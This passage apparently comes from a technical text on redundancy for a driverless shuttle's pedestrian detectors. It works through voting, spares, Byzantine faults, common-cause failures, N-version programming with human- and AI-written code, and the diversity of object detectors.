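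As an easy precaution, analysts can complete their own hazard list before they see any model output and then ask the model to find gaps, an arrangement Siddique describes. The shuttle's engineers would first list the umbrella, the low sun and the parked van from their own knowledge of the route, and a model might then add the person lying in the road.

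## Calculating what redundancy gains

The shuttle's fault tree allows the detector one missed person in about 1.4 million encounters. Suppose that after all the training the team can give it, a detector still misses one in 1,000. With redundancy, the shuttle can carry several such detectors and fail to brake only if more than one of them misses the same person. How much this helps depends on how designers combine the parts, and a poor arrangement can be worse than a single part.

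Butler (2008) warns in NASA's *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* that spare parts alone do not make a system fault-tolerant. The system also needs a mechanism to compare the parts, choose among their outputs and remove broken parts. A mistake in that mechanism can bring down a system even when all its parts work. In flight tests of an experimental F-16 fighter, most of the problems came from this kind of mechanism.

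### Stopping or carrying on

The right arrangement depends on whether the system may shut down after a fault (fail-safe) or has to keep working (fail-operational). Heinrich, Plinke and Braasch apply this distinction to cars in *Reliability-based safeguarding of automated traffic systems*. If a driver supervises the automation constantly, it can switch itself off. If the driver may look away but has to take over on request, the automation must keep working until the driver is ready. A driverless car has to bring itself to a state of minimal risk.

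For the shuttle, that usually means stopping, which takes a few seconds of working steering, computing and brakes.

Aircraft designers also specify how many faults a function must survive. According to *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001), automatic landing typically has to survive any single failure, while fly-by-wire, the electrical control of an aircraft's moving surfaces, has to survive two. Fly-by-wire is critical throughout the flight, whereas automatic landing is critical during only one phase. Butler considers such counts crude and prefers probabilities. A system that survives two faults can be less reliable than one that survives only one, if its parts fail much more often or it takes too long to remove a broken part.

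### Spares, pairs and votes

With a standby spare, one unit does the work and the spare replaces it if it fails. A hot spare runs all the time, so it can take over quickly, but it uses power and can wear out. A cold spare stays off until it is needed, which saves power but makes the changeover slower.

Malaiya (2020), in *Reliability Analysis Pt 2*, a university lecture, gives the reliability of a main unit with a spare as

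$$R_{\text{system}} = R_1 + C\,(1 - R_1)\,R_2$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the probabilities that the main unit and the spare work, and $C$, the coverage, is the probability that the system detects a failure of the main unit and switches to the spare successfully. If both units have a reliability of 0.7, the system's reliability is 0.91 with perfect coverage but only 0.805 with a coverage of 0.5.

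Butler's example of two computers is harsher, because an undetected fault in either one brings down the system. Each computer fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour. With 99% coverage, the system's probability of failing within an hour is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, one-fiftieth that of a single computer. With no coverage it is $2 \times 10^{-5}$, twice that of a single computer, because there are two computers that can fail.

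One way to detect a failure is to have two units do the same calculation and a comparator check that the results match. A mismatch shows that at least one unit is wrong, but not which one, so the comparator blocks the output. Aviation Today's *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward* (2003) describes avionics computers in which paired processors check each other on every clock cycle.

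A pair trades availability for integrity. If each unit works 99% of the time and failures are independent, both work only 98% of the time, so the pair stops delivering results more often than a single unit would. But it delivers a wrong result only if both units make the same mistake or the comparator fails. If the system also needs continuous service, designers can add a second pair to take over from the first. This requires four processors instead of the three needed for voting, although Butler notes that the software to manage them is much simpler.

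With majority voting, three units do the same work and the system uses the result that at least two of them share, so one failure causes no interruption. The voter can look for identical results if healthy units should agree exactly, or take the middle value if their readings differ slightly. With one faulty unit, the middle value is acceptable because it either comes from a healthy unit or lies between two healthy values.

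All of these arrangements are variants of a $k$-out-of-$n$ system, which works as long as at least $k$ of its $n$ units do. If the units fail independently and each has reliability $R$, then

$$R_{k/n} = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} R^i (1-R)^{n-i}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $i$ units work, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose them. A unit with one spare and perfect coverage is a 1-out-of-2 system. A comparing pair is a 2-out-of-2 system because it needs both units to deliver its service.

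### Two-out-of-three voting

A triple with a majority voter works if all three units work, which has probability $R^3$, or if exactly two do. There are three ways to choose the broken unit, so the second case has probability $3R^2(1-R)$. Adding the two gives

$$R_{2/3} = R^3 + 3R^2(1-R) = 3R^2 - 2R^3$$

With $R = 0.99$, the triple's reliability is 0.9997, so it fails about 1 time in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single unit. For a small failure probability $q = 1 - R$, the triple fails with probability about $3q^2$, so reducing each unit's failure probability tenfold reduces the triple's about a hundredfold.

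The same formula shows when voting reduces reliability. Setting $3R^2 - 2R^3$ equal to $R$ and dividing by $R$ gives $2R^2 - 3R + 1 = 0$, with solutions $R = 1$ and $R = 0.5$. Below 0.5, the triple is less reliable than one unit because the majority is more likely to be wrong than right. At $R = 0.4$, for example, the triple works only 35% of the time.

This matters for long missions, because every unit's reliability eventually falls below a half. If a unit fails at a constant rate $\lambda$, it survives to time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$ and has a mean life of $1/\lambda$. The mean life of the triple is

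$$\int_0^\infty \left(3e^{-2\lambda t} - 2e^{-3\lambda t}\right) dt = \frac{3}{2\lambda} - \frac{2}{3\lambda} = \frac{5}{6\lambda}$$

That is five sixths of the mean life of a single unit. With three units running, the first failure comes after $1/(3\lambda)$ on average. The next comes $1/(2\lambda)$ later and ends the service, although one unit still works.

Mean life is therefore a poor guide for a system that must be very reliable for a short time. Malaiya compares how long each design can run before its reliability drops below 95%, using units with a mean life of one year. A single unit can run for 0.05 years, or about 19 days, and a triple for 0.145 years, or about 53 days. The triple is more reliable than a single unit until about 0.69 years, when each unit's reliability has fallen to 0.5.

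These figures assume a perfect voter. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) analyzes imperfect voters in a computer that must run for as long as its own mean life. An unprotected machine would do so only 37% of the time, and triplicating the whole machine would reduce that to 31%. Reliability rises to 95% if designers divide the machine into 67 modules, triplicate each one, and put triplicated voters between them, even though the voting circuitry for each module fails one time in 1,000. Reliability peaks at 98.8% with about 1,000 modules. Beyond that, failures in the extra voters outweigh the benefit of smaller modules.

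### Adding repair

A triple is much more reliable if someone replaces a broken unit while the other two keep working. Engineers calculate the gain with a Markov model, which lists the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. The states here are three units working, two units working, and system failed. Each unit fails at rate $\lambda$, and a repair takes $1/\mu$ on average.

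| From | To | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| three working | two working | $3\lambda$ |
| two working | three working | $\mu$ |
| two working | failed | $2\lambda$ |

Let $T_3$ and $T_2$ be the mean times to system failure from the states with three and two working units. Then

$$T_3 = \frac{1}{3\lambda} + T_2, \qquad T_2 = \frac{1}{2\lambda + \mu} + \frac{\mu}{2\lambda + \mu}\,T_3$$

The equation for $T_2$ describes a race between the repair and the next failure. The system spends $1/(2\lambda+\mu)$ on average with two working units, and the repair wins with probability $\mu/(2\lambda+\mu)$. Solving the pair gives

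$$T_3 = \frac{5\lambda + \mu}{6\lambda^2}$$

With no repair, $\mu = 0$ and the result is again $5/(6\lambda)$. If each unit fails once in 1,000 hours and a repair takes ten hours, the triple lasts 17,500 hours on average, compared with 833 hours without repair and 1,000 for a single unit. Shortening the repair to one hour raises the triple's average life to 167,500 hours.

Repair can start only once somebody knows about the failure, and a voter masks failures by design. If the voter does not report disagreements, the system can run on two units for months while everyone believes it has three. In the model, $\mu$ is then effectively zero.

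When no technician is available, a system can instead stop counting the votes of a broken computer. Butler models a system of four computers that each fail at a rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, where the system takes one second to remove a faulty computer. The probability of system failure in a one-hour mission is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, and nearly all of it comes from another computer failing before the faulty one is removed. If removal took a minute, the probability would be about sixty times higher.

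The Markov model suits parts that break. It is of little use for analyzing cases where a learned detector misses people, because a fresh copy of the detector would miss them too.

### Components that send conflicting messages

Majority voting works if all healthy units start from the same input, but a single faulty part can give them different inputs. For example, a failing circuit may output a voltage that one computer reads as 0 and another as 1. Engineers call a fault that shows different values to different observers a Byzantine fault. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes the problem as one of generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

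Butler gives an example with three computers that exchange sensor readings and take the middle value. Two healthy computers read 176 and 177. The faulty one reads 107 but sends 207 to one of them and 7 to the other. One healthy computer has 176, 177 and 207, and takes 177. The other has 7, 176 and 177, and takes 176. The faulty computer, using its own reading of 107, also takes 176. A voter that requires exact matches then rejects the healthy computer that took 177, because the other two agree.

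A better voting rule cannot solve this with only three participants. Suppose a sensor unit S sends an order to computers P and Q, which then tell each other what they received. The design has to meet two conditions: healthy computers must act on the same order, and if S is healthy, they must act on the order it sent. Two cases show why this is impossible when one participant may be faulty:

1. S is healthy and sends "brake" to both computers. Q is faulty and reports to P that it received "hold". P must brake, because S is healthy.
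2. S is faulty and sends "brake" to P and "hold" to Q. Q is healthy and correctly reports "hold" to P.

P receives the same messages in both cases, so it must brake in both. By the same argument with the roles swapped, Q must hold whenever S sends it "hold". So in case 2, P and Q act on different orders even though both are healthy.

Lamport and colleagues extend the result to $f$ faulty participants. Suppose a method could handle $f$ faults among $3f$ participants. Three computers could then each simulate $f$ of those participants. One faulty computer would corrupt at most $f$ of them, which the method could handle by assumption, so the three computers could tolerate one fault. This contradicts the original result, so any working method needs at least $3f + 1$ participants.

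Four participants are enough to tolerate one fault. S sends its order to P, Q and R. Each of them passes what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of its three values. If S is healthy and R is faulty, P and Q each have two correct values and at most one wrong one. If S is faulty, the other three are healthy and pass on their values accurately, so they all have the same three values and reach the same decision.

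This is the classical setting, in which messages arrive intact and receivers know who sent them and can tell when one is missing. With unforgeable signatures, however, three participants would be enough to handle one fault, because P could see S's signature on both "brake" and "hold", which would prove that S was faulty.

The extra participants can be simpler than full computers. Butler describes a design from Draper Laboratory with three processors and three small relay circuits of about 50 logic gates each. The relays are electrically isolated, so they count as separate participants in the exchange, but they are far cheaper than processors and less likely to fail.

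### The Boeing 777's flight computers

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, combines several of these arrangements. Yeh (1998), in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, describes triple redundancy in computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, explains how a pilot's command reaches the control surfaces:

1. Sensors measure the position of the control column, wheel and pedals. Four actuator control units turn the measurements into digital values and send them out on three data buses.
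2. Three primary flight computers each calculate where every control surface should be. Each computer contains three processing lanes that do the calculation at the same time. One lane transmits the result, and any two lanes can declare the remaining one failed.
3. Each flight computer compares its command with those of the other two and sends the middle value of the three, so the actuator control units should receive identical commands.
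4. The actuator control units convert the commands into analogue signals for the hydraulic actuators. The rudder has three actuators, and each elevator and aileron has two.

Voting within each computer lets it keep working after losing a lane, and voting between computers lets the system keep working after losing a whole computer. An earlier Boeing patent, *Multiaxis redundant fly-by-wire primary flight control system* (Buus, 1996), describes left, centre and right channels that can each fly the aircraft if the other two fail.

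The 777's designers also applied voting to sensors. The flight computers use the middle reading of three radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. If one altimeter has already failed and the other two disagree by more than a set amount, the computers discard both readings because they cannot determine which is right. By contrast, the original MCAS had no second reading to compare.

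Nine lanes of the same design could all contain the same mistake. The three lanes in each computer therefore use different processors and different compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions), according to *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (Yeh, 2005). A computer can then keep working after a mistake in one processor or compiler. With only two dissimilar lanes, it could detect the mistake but would have to shut down.

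The repair rules follow the logic of the Markov model by requiring faster repair when less redundancy remains. Bartley reports that an airline may fly a 777 for ten days with two of the nine lanes out of service, provided they are in different computers. If a whole flight computer is out, the limit is one day.

Butler criticises designs like this because their computers do not share a clock. The 777's computers therefore sample their inputs at slightly different times and produce slightly different outputs. Engineers have to choose how much difference to tolerate before declaring a computer faulty, and they may have to choose again whenever the control software changes. Butler prefers synchronised computers, whose outputs match exactly unless one is faulty, because engineers can then test the voting separately from the control software.

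Airbus has used flight computers that each contain a command unit and a monitoring unit, with separate hardware and different software, according to a paper hosted by the electronics maker DDC. If the two units' results differ, control passes to another computer. This design combines comparing pairs with spares, while Boeing relies more on voting.

### Two detectors on the shuttle

In the illustrative example, the shuttle has two detectors, each with its own camera. Each detector misses one person in 1,000, and either can trigger the brakes. The detectors fail to trigger the brakes only if both miss the same person. If they fail independently, the probability is

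$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

At one encounter per driving hour, this comes to one failure in a million driving hours, which just meets the target but leaves no allowance for failures in the rest of the shuttle. In the fault tree, the brakes, camera and computer had a combined failure probability of $3 \times 10^{-7}$. To meet the target with these included, each detector could miss at most one person in about 1,200.

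Because either detector can trigger the brakes, the shuttle also brakes for the false alarms of both. Suppose each detector falsely reports a person once every ten driving hours. A shuttle with two detectors then brakes needlessly about once every five hours. Over the 500,000 hours that the fleet of 100 shuttles drives each year, that would happen about 100,000 times, compared with 50,000 with one detector per shuttle. Each time, a standing passenger may fall or a car behind may run into the shuttle.

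The table compares this with other arrangements. It assumes that all errors are independent and that two false alarms count as agreement if they fall within the same second.

| Arrangement | People missed | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 1,000 | every 10 hours |
| Two, either can brake | 1 in 1,000,000 | every 5 hours |
| Two, both must agree | 1 in 500 | every 360,000 hours |
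| Three, two must agree | 1 in 330,000 | every 120,000 hours |
| Three, any can brake | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | every 3.3 hours |

Majority voting nearly eliminates needless braking, but it misses three times as many people as the target allows, because two detectors that miss a person can outvote the one that detects them. Voting suits an aircraft's elevator, for which a wrong movement in either direction can be dangerous. For the shuttle, needless braking is usually the safer mistake, so it makes more sense to let either detector apply the brakes. This also avoids the problem of conflicting messages, provided each detector has its own connection to the brakes and can apply them alone.

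The team could try to reduce the false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before either detector reports a person, but both detectors would then miss more people. If each missed one in 700 instead of one in 1,000, the pair would miss about one in 490,000, roughly twice what the target allows.

Every figure in the table depends on independence. For two detectors A and B, the general formula is

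$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses})$$

where the last term is the probability that B misses a person whom A has already missed. The calculation for the shuttle sets this term to one in 1,000, as if the people A misses were no harder to see than anyone else. But A is more likely to miss someone under an umbrella or in front of a low sun, and B has to find that same person in much the same light.

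## Making redundant parts fail differently

On 4 June 1996, the European Space Agency's first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that this happened about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, about 3,700 metres up. The rocket carried two units that measured its position and movement. One was active, and the other ran as a hot spare with identical hardware and software.

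The software came from the older Ariane 4. According to the news site BTW Media, one function converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal motion into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On this flight the number exceeded that limit, so the conversion raised an error and the unit shut down, as its specification required. Both units failed this way, about one data cycle apart. Ariane 5 did not need the function after lift-off. The engineers had left the new rocket's trajectory out of the units' specification, and their full-system tests simulated the units' outputs instead of using the real units.

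The spare protected the rocket against a broken unit, but neither unit had broken. The formula for the reliability of a main unit with a spare must use the chance that the spare works when the main unit has just failed, and for this fault that chance was zero. Afterwards, ESA planned to simulate real trajectories on the units' electronics and to review how its systems manage double failures, according to its *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*.

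A common-cause failure is the failure of several redundant parts for one shared reason. Industries define the term differently, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* collects several of their definitions. The nuclear industry's covers two or more components that are in a failed state at about the same time because of a shared cause. The definition in IEC 61508 also requires the whole system to fail. If one cause disables three of a plant's four pumps but the fourth keeps the system working, the event counts under the nuclear definition but not the IEC one. An engineer who counts only IEC events will therefore underestimate how often components fail from a shared cause.

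### The beta factor

Engineers often calculate common-cause failure with the beta-factor model. As exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems* explains, the model splits each part's failure rate in two. A fraction $\beta$ of the failures come from causes that hit all the redundant parts together, and the rest are independent. If each of the shuttle's two detectors misses a fraction $p$ of people, then

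$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

Suppose 5% of each detector's misses are shared. With $p$ at one in 1,000, the shared term is $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and the independent term is $9 \times 10^{-7}$. Together the detectors would miss about 5.1 people in 100,000, about 50 times the target of one in a million. The fleet of 100 shuttles would fail to brake about 25 times a year instead of once every two years.

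Squaring shrinks the independent term but doesn't affect the shared term. Redundancy can therefore reduce misses by a factor of at most $1/\beta$, which here is 20, however many detectors the shuttle carries. A third detector of the same kind would lower the combined miss rate only from 5.09 to 5.00 in 100,000. To meet the target with two detectors and the same $\beta$, each could miss at most one person in 50,000. Halving $\beta$ helps about as much as halving the miss rate of both detectors.

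The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every part, and so gives a pair and a triple the same common-cause rate. It also needs a value for $\beta$, which engineers using IEC 61508 get by scoring the system's design and operation against a checklist. Estimating $\beta$ is harder for software. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the model to software in digital control systems, for which there is little operational data. They look for coupling mechanisms, the shared properties that allow one cause to make several components fail together. Two detectors trained on the same images clearly share such a property, but knowing this is not enough to estimate $\beta$.

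### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Ariane's designers could have had two teams write the software separately. In N-version programming, several teams implement one specification without contacting each other, and the system votes on their programs' results. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why such versions still tend to fail together.

Their argument starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a version fails on input $x$, where the version is a random pick from all those that a development process might produce. Two versions picked independently both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

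$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The term $(E[\theta])^2$ is what independence would predict. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose 99% of the shuttle's encounters are easy, with one miss in 10,000, and 1% are hard, with a miss rate of 9%. The average is still about one miss in 1,000. But two such detectors both miss

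$$0.99 \times 0.0001^2 + 0.01 \times 0.09^2 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

of the people they meet, about 80 times what independence predicts. Within any single encounter the two detectors are independent. However, if detector A has missed someone, the encounter was a hard one with a probability of about 90%, and detector B does badly on hard encounters too.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that come from different development processes. Each process has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure probability becomes

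$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one process tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. This is the argument for forced diversity, in which the designer requires separate teams to use different methods instead of hoping they will think differently.

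Suppose low sun is hard for a camera-based detector, heavy rain is hard for a laser-based one, and each condition makes up a separate 1% of encounters. With the same miss rates as before, both detectors miss about one person in five million, a fifth of the rate expected if their misses were independent. But if a tenth of the camera's hard encounters are also hard for the laser, the joint miss rate rises to eight times the target. The system meets the target only if this overlap is no more than about 1%.

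Almeida, Gashi and colleagues conclude from these models that independence between versions is possible but probably unlikely (*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, 2026). The models explain why versions fail together but cannot predict how often, because nobody knows the difficulty functions in advance.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment and its repetition

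In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same NASA specification. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same team later traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

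In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models that use software tools to write, run and correct programs. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Twelve combinations produced no program, five produced one that crashed immediately, and four produced one that failed at least one of the 200 tests. They ran the remaining 48 versions on the million inputs.

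To test for independence, Ron and colleagues used each version's failure rate to calculate how often two or more versions would fail on the same input by chance. They calculated about 115 times in a million, but the actual number was 429, an excess of 29 standard deviations. Writing in different languages did not remove the overlap. Among the 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both versions failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The agents worked separately, so they could not have copied one another.

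One geometrical mistake caused most of the failures. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake will wrongly report that the points do not fit in a circle of radius 8. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles, which careful coding could not have resolved.

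Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible triples and had the versions in each triple vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for triples, which they call strong evidence that the method is useful. But much of the apparent gain comes from outvoting one bad version, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of all the failures of the 48 versions combined. The other 47 average only about 173 failures each.

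The worst triples still failed on 419 inputs. If 18 of the 48 versions shared the same 419 failures, 5,406 triples would contain at least two of those versions and fail on all 419 inputs. If the other triples never failed, the mean over all triples would be 130.96 failures, almost exactly the reported 130.99. So voting seems to have removed nearly every failure except those from one widely shared mistake.

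Of the 48 versions, 27 had no failures, so a team with a million checked answers could find one of those and use it instead of voting. Voting is worthwhile when a team has no such answers, which is the usual situation. The experiment also covers only one specification, with one program from each combination.

### Pairs and votes among AI-written programs

Cost was always a large objection to N-version programming, and language models have nearly removed it. Almeida and colleagues used 14 models to generate almost 25,000 programs for each of three programming-contest problems, and compared them with human programs from an online archive that predates language models. They measured improvement as the average failure probability of single programs divided by that of pairs, where a pair fails only if both programs do. If programs failed independently with probability $p$, this ratio would be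 $1/p$.

The table gives the ratio for two of the problems. In "3n+1" the program finds the longest run in a family of number sequences, and in "Factovisors" it decides whether one number divides the factorial of another.

| Pair | 3n+1, single programs fail 1 in 10,000 | Factovisors, single programs fail 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two AI programs | 3,345 | 119 |
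| One human, one AI | 6,342 | 407 |
| Independent failures | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The mixed pairs do best in both columns, as Littlewood and Miller's argument would suggest, because programs written by people and by models tend to fail on different inputs. On 3n+1, about three quarters of the test cases caused some 43% of the human programs to fail, but only about 2.5% of those from commercial models. Some mixed pools even do better than they would if their programs failed independently. In the Factovisors column, however, the best pairs achieve less than half a percent of the gain that independent failures would bring.

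The ratio can also mislead. Pairing human programs with those from weaker, openly available models produced a ratio of more than 2.9 million on 3n+1. Almeida and colleagues call this value deceptive, because nearly all the reliability came from the human program. The weaker program failed often, but seldom on the same inputs. A designer should therefore also check the pair's absolute failure rate.

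Results for voting are less favourable. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 problems in five programming languages. Single programs were fully correct 88% of the time, groups of three with a majority vote 90%, and groups of five 91%. Voting achieved less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and only about a quarter when the same model wrote all the programs. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where a designer most wants an independent check.

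Failures that looked different often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that most of the programs made the same mistake. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. A team would have overestimated the programs' diversity by comparing lists of failed tests.

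The evidence on using different programming languages is mixed. Almeida and colleagues found large gains from pairing an AI program in C++ with one in Java. Nogueira and colleagues found that language mattered much less than the choice of model, and Ron and colleagues found the same geometrical mistake in all three languages they used. The most likely explanation is that changing the language helps with faults that depend on it, such as slow execution or numeric overflow, but cannot correct a misunderstanding of the problem.

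Nogueira and colleagues also found that no combination beat the best single model. The best pair reached 97%, while the better model in that pair reached 98% alone. With a majority vote, two weaker programs can overrule a better one. The shuttle avoids this by letting either detector apply the brakes.

### Ways to make detectors differ

A second copy of a trained network fails on the same inputs as the first, as the second unit did on Ariane 5. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, list several things that designers of autonomous vehicles can vary, including sensors, network designs, training data and development tools. They advise against assuming that redundant parts fail independently and recommend measuring the correlation between failures wherever possible. For the shuttle, each option removes some shared causes of failure and leaves others.

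| Second detector | Cause it no longer shares | Cause it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, second camera | dirt on one lens | nobody with an umbrella in the training pictures |
| Different network, same training pictures | quirks of one network design | the same gap in the pictures |
| Different network and pictures, same kind of camera | gaps in one collection of pictures | low sun behind the pedestrian |
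| Laser scanner with its own network | loss of contrast in the camera image | a parked van that hides the pedestrian |

The van blocks any sensor on the shuttle that needs a clear line of sight. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe moving part of the sensing off the vehicle, which could help here. A camera across the street could detect the pedestrian and alert the shuttle by radio. The shuttle would then depend on a radio link and on equipment that somebody else may maintain, and the camera would cover only one stretch of the route.

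Designers also combine several networks on one vehicle into an ensemble, in which an adjudicator merges their outputs. They may train the networks in parallel on different samples of the data, or one after another so that each concentrates on the errors of those before it. Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one network, which it runs repeatedly with different neurons switched off at random to compare the results. The comparison gives a useful indication of uncertainty, but it offers little protection against a gap in the training data because all the runs depend on the same data.

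Networks can also specialise. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a radio-controlled model car in which one network detected whether the car was on a straight or in a corner and passed control to a network trained for that case. Early results were much better than with a single network, but the first network sometimes selected the wrong specialist, which introduced a new common cause of failure.

When two redundant parts disagree, the system needs a way to decide which to trust. Bloomfield and colleagues' experimental driverless golf cart measured distance with a laser scanner and a stereo camera. With only two measurements, a majority vote was impossible, so the cart relied mainly on the laser and used the camera as a check. This works well for distances because two wrong measurements will seldom match. But comparing two detectors can't reveal that both have missed a person, because both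 report nobody, just as they would if the road were clear.

### Measuring coverage and certainty

Choosing detectors that look different on paper does not show that they fail differently. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two measures for this. For each image, let $O$ be the set of all real objects and false alarms, and let $E_i$ be the items that detector $i$ gets wrong, either by missing a real object or by reporting one that is not there. Then

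$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{|\bigcap_i E_i|}{|O|}, \qquad \text{certainty} = 1 - \frac{|\bigcup_i E_i|}{|O|}$$

and both are averaged over all the images. Coverage is the share of items that at least one detector gets right. Certainty is the share that all of them get right.

For example, suppose three people stand in front of the shuttle. Both detectors find Ann, only detector A finds Ben, and neither finds Carl. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. If A also reports a litter bin as a person, the bin counts as a fourth item. Only B is right about it, so coverage rises to 3/4 and certainty falls to 1/4.

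Nagao and Machida interpret coverage as the best result that any way of combining the detectors could achieve. In the example, that result may be out of reach, because Ben and the bin each have one vote, from A, and no rule that only counts votes can keep Ben and discard the bin. A false alarm can also raise coverage even though the detectors find no more people, so a team that cares mainly about missed pedestrians should calculate coverage for real people alone.

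Nagao and Machida tested the measures on images from a driving simulator. They compared two ways of adding diversity: running more models on the images from one camera, and running one model on images from up to five cameras spread over 1.2 metres across the front of the car.

| Arrangement | Coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one camera | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| Two models, one camera | 0.904 | 0.725 |
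| Five models, one camera | 0.956 | 0.628 |
| One model, five cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 |

A second model added as much coverage as four extra cameras. This makes sense because cameras a few decimetres apart see nearly the same scene, so the same network makes nearly the same mistakes on their images. Models of different designs also complemented each other better than models from one family. The best pair, two unrelated designs, reached a coverage of 0.929, while pairs within the YOLO family of detectors reached only about 0.85.

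The errors were still far from independent. With two models, both were wrong on 9.6% of items and at least one was wrong on 27.5%, so their separate error rates add up to 37.1%. With that total, independent errors would make both models wrong on at most about 3.4% of items, and the actual overlap was nearly three times that.

Nagao and Machida recommend choosing a third model that has low certainty when paired with each of the two already in use, since this indicates that it behaves differently from both. In their example, the rule selected a model that raised coverage to 0.947, compared with 0.941 for an alternative. The difference is small and comes from one simulated town.

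### Trends that surveys called promising

Cheng and colleagues identified diverse redundancy, information fusion (merging results from several sources) and runtime monitoring as main routes to dependable driving systems. Nagao and Machida's results support diverse redundancy, at least in simulation, but show that fusion can cancel the benefit. They scored the merged output by mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure for object detectors that runs from 0 to 1. The best single model scored 0.588. Four models together scored 0.609 when the system kept objects that at least half of them detected, but 0.493 when it kept only objects that all four detected. When they added a fifth model, every merging rule they tried scored below the best single model.

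Using five cameras instead of one lowered accuracy from 0.522 to between 0.308 and 0.387, although coverage rose. Part of this drop comes from the test, which scored every camera's results against what the central camera could see. A system that corrected for each camera's position might do better.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) treats full triplication of hardware as the baseline for safety-critical uses such as avionics. It describes adaptive and approximate redundancy as promising for applications that tolerate some error, including chips that run neural networks. An adaptive system might run two copies and start a third only when they disagree. An approximate system saves energy and chip area, for instance by comparing only the most significant digits of each result.

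These techniques address faults in the chip, such as a memory cell that changes value when a radiation particle hits it. They can keep the shuttle's network running as trained, but they cannot make it detect a person it has learned to miss. Evidence that they work should therefore be used to assess the shuttle's hardware, not its miss rate. Common causes are a growing concern even for chips. As circuits shrink, one particle is more likely to corrupt several neighbouring cells, and Flad and colleagues warn that this can defeat triplication if the copies are too close together.

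Using AI to write multiple versions of a program has made the most practical progress, because a team can now obtain dozens of versions cheaply. The 2026 experiments support using these versions to catch mistakes peculiar to one program, but not multiplying their failure rates together. The experiments tested self-contained programs with exact answers, whereas the shuttle's detector has to interpret pictures.

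Cheng and colleagues noted in 2019 that diverse sensors and networks lacked a rigorous argument that no situation within the operational design domain defeats all the versions at once. The shuttle's team could try to make that argument with measurements. To show that the laser misses no more than one in 1,000 of the people whom the camera misses, the team would have to examine several thousand of the camera's misses. If the camera misses one person per 1,000 encounters, collecting that many misses would take several million encounters.

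## Deciding how far to trust a learned component, and verifying it

Establishing one fact about two detectors takes a lot of driving, with several million encounters. The less the shuttle's safety depends on a detector, the less the team has to show about it, so the team should decide early how much to rely on each detector.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour surrounding learned components with simpler guards. They place this approach at one end of a spectrum and assurance of the component itself at the other. A design's place on the spectrum depends on how much its safety argument relies on the component's own quality.

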